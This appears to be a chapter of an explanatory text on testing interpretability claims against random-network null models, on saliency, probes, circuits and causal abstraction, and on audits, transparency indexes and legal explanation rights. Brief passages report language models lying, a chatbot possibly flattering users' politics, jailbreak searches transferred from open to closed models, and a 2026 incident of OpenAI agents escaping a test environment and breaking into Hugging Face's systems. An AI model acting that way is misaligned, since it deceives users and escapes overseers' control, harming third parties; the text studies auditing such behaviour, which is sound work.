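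The researchers also trained a probe on the random network, and the probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. A random network scrambles its input but still tends to give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "wonderful" and which with "awful". The probe's success therefore does not show that the network computes sentiment.

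It is therefore fairer to compare probes on a trained network with probes on random networks than with guessing. In a larger test on 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random versions. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network starts with for each word.

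Another test used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Layers with random weights reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Training added some geographic information to these layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

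### Heat maps that survive randomisation

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested the heat maps that mark which pixels influenced an image classifier. They replaced the network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps of plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. An outline of a bird seems a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so people cannot spot this failure by looking at the map.

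Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird's shape was still visible in the map after several rounds of randomisation, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the picture and a baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless.

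Later work narrowed the finding. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified reacted to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result also depends on which pictures are used. In its experiments on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed the randomisation test.

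Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation is true. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed when the model's parameters were randomised, and takes this as a sign that they highlight what the model sees. But a map of pure noise calculated from the parameters would also change.

### Probes that memorise

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for one layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

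| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large one could have learned almost any labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

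*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method, which reads a property by prompting the model, got 74.48% of the random labels right. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The method may have done well on random labels because they depend only on the word, which activations usually identify. Low selectivity therefore casts doubt on a probe's result without refuting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says low selectivity leaves open whether a probe has used the intended property or something else.

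Researchers can design a control to test whether a probe relies on a shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a chain of thought would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

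### Readable features in untrained models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to ones trained on versions of those models with random parameters. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge which words activated the features. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. The labels scored near chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

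For example, one feature in an untrained model had a label that included "people who train others", but it responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis lessons, medical simulators and sports shoes. Most features in models with random weights responded to one word or a few. Trained models differed in a way that the average score did not show. Their later layers had features that responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still matched their labels well.

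Heap and colleagues' result is a reason to distrust a high average score for labels, and to report the score for a random model next to it. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and they cite earlier studies of chess models and single-layer language models in which trained and random models were easy to tell apart.

### Thousands of circuits for one small network

A convincing explanation may be wrong even when the network is trained rather than random. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. Each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in an average of about 536 ways, for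 a total of over 45,000 interpretations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for detecting "exactly one". One checks for "at least one" and "not both", and the other checks for "the first without the second" or "the second without the first". They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 places altogether.

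As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. These totals overstate the variety, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The networks are also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, though they want to see this demonstrated. In a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

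### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to check whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers first specify how the network's activations correspond to the algorithm's variables. They then copy the activations supposed to represent one variable from a run on one input into a run on another, make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the outputs match. The share of swaps for which they match is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

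Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, translations matched randomly initialized language models to an algorithm with 100% accuracy on a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence. If a network's activations still distinguish its inputs, the translation can calculate the algorithm's variables itself, much as a large probe can learn a task itself.

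The proof does not apply to linear translations, which most researchers use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But linear translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes translations that combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable. In one of its tasks, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter translations avoid some of these errors but miss meaningful representations in harder tasks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

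### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Chance correlations in the random BERT | More data, repeated runs, corrections for multiple comparisons |
| Poor fit | A weighted sum that cannot reproduce the four-row loan table | A different form of explanation |
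| Several explanations fit equally well | The many circuits for "exactly one" | Fewer permitted explanations, or new interventions |
| Measuring something other than the claim | Reporting readable sentiment as proof that the network computes it | Null models, or a narrower claim |

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from its rivals. Repeating the same measurement on more data cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same result every time. The paper attributes this problem to underspecification and overdetermination.

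Underspecification means that there are too few observations, or the permitted explanations are too flexible, to single out one explanation. Suppose a regulator has records of 200 applicants and a probe with thousands of parameters. Many settings of those parameters will fit all the records, some by memorising individual applicants, and they will give different results for new applicants. Limiting the probe to a weighted sum of a few activations rules out most of these settings.

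A behaviour is overdetermined when the network contains several pathways that can each produce it alone. Suppose neurons A and B in a bank's network are both active when an applicant was born abroad, and the network refuses anyone for whom at least one of them is active. A regulator who switches off only A, and then only B, finds that no decision changes either time. She may conclude that the network ignores place of birth, but switching off both neurons would make it approve everyone.

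A circuit with only neuron A reproduces every decision, and so does one with only neuron B. A regulator who prefers the smallest circuit cannot choose between these two and will rule out the correct explanation, which includes both neurons. The regulator can identify the correct explanation by switching on one neuron at a time for an applicant born in the country.

| | A switched on | B switched on |
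|---|---|---|
| What the network does | refuses | refuses |
| Prediction if only A matters | refuses | approves |
| Prediction if only B matters | approves | refuses |
| Prediction if either is enough | refuses | refuses |

This adapts an example from the paper, which proves that these extra interventions single out the circuit with both neurons. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try, because a backup pathway may operate only for certain inputs.

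### Testing an explanation step by step

The paper's recommendations, together with the lessons of earlier studies, suggest a procedure that the regulator could follow.

1. State the question. "Can a probe read place of birth?" and "Does place of birth change decisions?" require different experiments. She should also specify which applicants the answer covers and what would count as an error.
2. Choose null models. A fully random network tests whether training matters at all. Randomising only the later layers tests whether they add to the embeddings, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe would fit anything.
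3. Report uncertainty. She should repeat the analysis with other samples and random seeds, and if several explanations fit, report all of them.
4. Predict a new intervention. She should write down what the explanation implies for an experiment that nobody has run yet, then run it.
5. Compare the result with a simpler method. If changing the address on an application reveals the same dependence, she may not need a circuit.

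The comparison with null models can give a p-value:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of null models and k is the number that score at least as well as the real one. If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If 3 of 100 do, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Several null models need only one run of the network, so the test is practical even for large models. The paper does not require all this of exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses rather than confirm them.

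### Models with a known answer

A null model tests whether a method finds things that are not there. Researchers also need a model with a planted property, to test whether the method finds something they know is present. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did this with its pictures of two objects, where the researchers knew which object determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object.

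Heap and colleagues created artificial data from 512 known features packed into 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Sparse autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly if the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty was in the right range. Most designs in the artificial test described earlier did far worse, so success depends heavily on the data and settings.

Planted tests have also exposed weaknesses in other methods. Activation oracles often failed to name a secret word, and the correlation-based audit usually misjudged a planted shortcut. But a method that passes such tests may still fail on properties a model acquired in ordinary training, because those may be more entangled with everything else it learned.

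### One true mechanism or a useful model?

Some researchers hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that an explanation is true if it describes that algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a theory of what it means to implement an algorithm, and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. On this realist view, the 45,000 interpretations of a six-neuron network are a serious problem because most contradict one another.

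Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the model for a stated purpose. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over patching. Critics showed that it can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, so the resulting explanation may misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the explanations still predict the model's behaviour and let people change it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

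*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours the pragmatic view, but argues that realists and pragmatists need the same tests. A realist cannot claim to have found the true algorithm unless the evidence rules out other algorithms, and a pragmatist can be fooled by a result that looks useful but that a random network would also give. How many other explanations a pragmatist has to rule out depends on the purpose. The explanation that only neuron A matters is good enough for predicting the bank's decisions. But if the bank deleted A to end the discrimination, it would go on refusing the same applicants.

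## What outsiders can learn through audits and disclosure

The regulator in the last example needed a copy of the bank's network to switch neurons on and off. Most outsiders have much less access. A journalist may have only the bank's published report, and a customer can only send an application and read the answer. An audit is a structured check in which someone outside the company tests whether a system meets a stated standard. What an auditor can establish depends on what the company lets her see.

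### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and analyse outputs. White-box access adds the parameters, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, the auditor may also see the probability of each possible token. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

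| What the auditor has | What she can establish about the bank's model | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the bank says about its target, data and tests | Whether it is true |
| Queries | What the model decides for the applications she sends | Why, and what it does with other applications |
| Internal access | Whether activations reveal place of birth, and whether changing them changes decisions | Which of the bank's choices led to this |
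| Data and training records | What target the bank chose and whom its records leave out | How the finished model behaves, unless she can also run it |

Access to a model's internals cannot always replace records about the people it assesses. Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' medical records to trace the hospital model's bias to its prediction target, which was cost. The model's activations alone would not have shown that some patients were sicker than their costs suggested.

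Outsiders differ in how much information they have access to. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), companies that use another firm's model are often the first to detect an incident. They usually have logs of prompts and of the model's actions, but no parameters or training data. A regulator who arrives afterwards typically has only inputs and outputs, and needs the model's owner to cooperate for anything more. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that developers' own teams have the deepest access, but users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss.

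### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that audits are not rigorous enough if the auditor can see only a model's inputs and outputs. She can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and may miss rare failures. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. With access to the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, she can search for failures much more efficiently than by trial and error. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on open models and then trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor who can train the model further can also look for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

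Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Queries can only give her examples of answers that do or do not seem to flatter. Casper and colleagues suggest that she would have stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to users' politics if no classifier could read those politics from the model's activations. In practice, she can only report that the classifiers she tried failed, and another might succeed.

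Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit needs at least the ability to query the system. Queries give concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, work for any type of model, and let auditors test cases that have not yet come up. They also carry less risk for the developer than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because queries may be necessary for every audit but insufficient for some questions.

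In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested which audit questions require more of these resources. They trained small networks as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network, and how many of the audited model's layers it could read. More queries and a large enough auditing network helped most in estimating a gap between two groups. Access to the model's layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs.

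The results differed when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's answer to some other input. Given only yes-or-no answers, the auditing network did no better than guessing (AUC of about 0.50). Seeing the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by a further 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it still carries details of the input that later layers lose.

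In the third test, the auditor had to recognise lies by four large language models. With 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, it achieved an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). But even with all the data and access available, its average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from its training data. More access sometimes made the result worse, perhaps because the auditing network learned details of one kind of lie. The models in the first two tests had only five inputs each, so the exact figures may not apply to real audits.

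### How much access auditors get

Developers are reluctant to open their models because they fear losing trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk. An auditor could run her analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the parameters, or write them using a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. She could also work at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Other industries already accept such inspections. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

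*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to leading AI systems is still often limited to queries, and that the developer decides whether to grant it. Access was restricted even after a serious incident in 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Such an investigation can reveal a lot about the agreed questions, but it might not find problems outside them.

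### Measuring a gap in approval rates

Suppose a regulator with query access wants to know whether the bank approves applicants born in the country more often than applicants born abroad. She sends applications from both groups and calculates

gap = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the share of native-born applicants approved and p₂ the share of foreign-born applicants approved. A gap of zero is called demographic parity. The gap in a sample varies by chance, and its standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

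SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

In this formula, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of queries in the two groups. With 200 queries per group and approval rates near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the bank approves 104 of the 200 native-born applicants and 92 of the 200 foreign-born ones, the gap is 6 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 6 ± 9.8 points, or roughly −4 to 16, so the regulator cannot rule out that the bank treats the groups equally or favours the foreign-born.

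A test of this size would detect a true gap of 5 points only about 17% of the time, and a gap of 10 points about half the time. With 1,600 queries per group, it would detect the 5-point gap about 80% of the time. The smaller group limits precision, so if only 20 of the 400 applications came from people born abroad, the standard error would be more than 11 points.

The applications must also resemble real ones. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) that one auditor seldom has enough realistic cases, because records such as job applications are private. They propose that several auditors query the model with their own cases and share only the counts. The auditors should add these counts instead of averaging their gaps, as this example shows.

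| | Native-born approved | Foreign-born approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor in a rich district | 80 of 100 | 9 of 10 | −10 points |
| Auditor in a poor district | 2 of 10 | 30 of 100 | −10 points |
| Both together | 82 of 110 | 39 of 110 | +39 points |

Each auditor finds that the bank favours foreign-born applicants, but overall it approves far more native-born ones, because most of them live in the rich district. The overall figure is the correct demographic parity gap for these 220 applications, but it does not show whether the bank discriminates, since the difference between districts may reflect income. Some auditors may also report false counts when results are pooled. In one experiment, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make an unfair model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore collect counts in rounds and give less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent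 over time.

A regulator can test whether a model uses the place of birth recorded in an application by sending the application twice and changing only that field. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single changed decision proves that it uses the field. The test can miss a model that infers place of birth from other details.

### Protecting an audit from altered answers

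A provider can answer auditors differently from customers, so a small measured gap does not guarantee that customers receive equal treatment.

One defence against altered answers is to compare them with what the auditor already knows. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor has a private collection of cases with known correct answers. If the provider alters answers to close a fairness gap, some will become wrong, and too many errors will make the auditor suspicious. The paper proves that the collection must stay secret, because a provider that knows what the auditor will accept can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

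This check works best on easy tasks. Because even honest providers' models make mistakes, the auditor has to tolerate about as many errors as the best known models make. For deciding whether people in photographs are smiling, the gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero as the number of queries grew. In three harder cases, including predicting employment from census records, some unfairness could remain hidden even with 5,000 queries. The auditor also has to pay for correct answers from an independent source, which do not exist for every decision.

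*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes another defence, a three-step audit that hides which queries count.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases.
2. The provider records the model's answer to every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, which would expose any later change.
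3. The auditor looks up a random selection of the answers using private information retrieval, a technique that keeps the provider from learning which entries she reads.

She then calculates the gap from her selection. She also includes some check cases for which she knows the model's real answer, for instance because she got it as an ordinary customer. The provider does not know which answers she will read, so it has to alter answers throughout the larger set to be reasonably sure of passing. This makes it more likely to alter a check case.

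Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for a model trained on the COMPAS records, assuming that its provider wanted to hide half of a 16-point gap between racial groups. Using 50 hidden check cases raised the chance of catching the provider from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90%. The higher figure assumes that the provider removes the whole gap from the larger set to pass reliably. A provider willing to fail half the time could alter about half as many answers, and the check cases would then catch it no more often than an ordinary audit. For a model that labelled hate speech, the chance of detection was 1.5% in an ordinary audit and 2.8% with check cases, because the gap was under one point and one group was small.

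The method requires modest computation, and each lookup takes less than four seconds even in the largest database tested. But the provider must answer more cases than the auditor will use, and the regulator needs the power to require this. If the agreed cases do not resemble those of real customers, passing the audit is weak evidence of how the provider treats those customers.

Cryptographic proofs can cover the decisions customers receive. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. In *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), the provider commits to one model, and customers' queries leave records that the provider cannot later alter. The provider then proves, without showing the auditor the model's parameters, that this model produced the answers to a random sample of these queries and that the gap between groups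 is below a public limit.

Such proofs need the provider's cooperation and a lot of computation. The audit took about ten seconds per customer query for a network with 42.5 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a language model a thousand times larger would need nearly three hours per query. *FairZK* (2025) avoids checking individual answers by calculating a fairness measure from the parameters and summary information about the inputs. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, but this proof concerns the model in general, not the decisions that particular customers received.

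A proof also shows only that a model meets the specified standard. A valid proof that the hospital model predicted cost about equally well for both groups would not have revealed its bias.

### Model cards and the transparency index

Outsiders can read published documents without special access. A model card describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs poorly. A data sheet describes how people collected a data set and what it leaves out. A system card covers a whole product, including its safeguards and safety tests. These documents can expose problems that are hard to find through queries. For example, developers could have anticipated the shortcut that the X-ray network learned if a data sheet had given the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

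But developers write these documents themselves. Biswas and colleagues point out that auditors cannot independently verify the documents, which may not match how the system behaves. Biswas and colleagues therefore rely only on the answers that auditors collect.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how much 13 developers of large general-purpose models disclose. Their 100 indicators covered the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. Seven of the companies submitted reports on their practices. The team gathered information on the other six itself, with help from AI agents whose findings people checked. The companies could then respond to the team's scoring.

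| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

IBM had the highest score in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney had the lowest, at 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the models' effects on the economy. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot rule out that overlap raised the results.

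The fall from 2024 may overstate how much more secretive companies became, because the team made several indicators stricter and added companies that it had not scored before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. The new companies cannot account for the whole fall, since Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. The index measures how much companies disclose, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe or fair, or that anyone can explain its decisions.

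### What a refused applicant can demand

An applicant usually cannot audit a system, but the law may entitle her to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, in an understandable form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much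 the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make using a system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when a decision significantly affects someone. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to that person, unless other EU law already provides this right. The original date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so people may be unable to rely on it before then.

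In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell them they can request those reasons. A lender cannot just say that an applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how each factor counted against the applicant.

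A lender with a readable model can take the reasons directly from its rules or points. If the model is a black box that uses a fixed set of inputs, a counterfactual explanation may help the lender meet the European duty. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. However, a lender that has several true counterfactuals can leave out the most embarrassing one.

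Shapley values can help lenders choose the main reasons for a refusal, which they must give in the United States, but the result depends on whom they compare the applicant with. If the lender compares the refused applicant who has income but no savings with someone who has neither, her lack of savings gets a value of zero. If the lender compares her with the average applicant, it gets −0.175, which identifies it as the reason. The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who narrowly qualified. The method must also not give nonzero values to inputs that the model ignores, as some versions do when inputs vary together.

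If a bank uses a language model to decide on applications, it cannot just pass on the reasons the model writes, since these may omit what influenced the decision. It would have to change the facts stated in an application and check whether the decision changes. Probes and circuits could help the bank investigate further, but a list of activations would explain no more to the applicant than the formula that the Court found inadequate.
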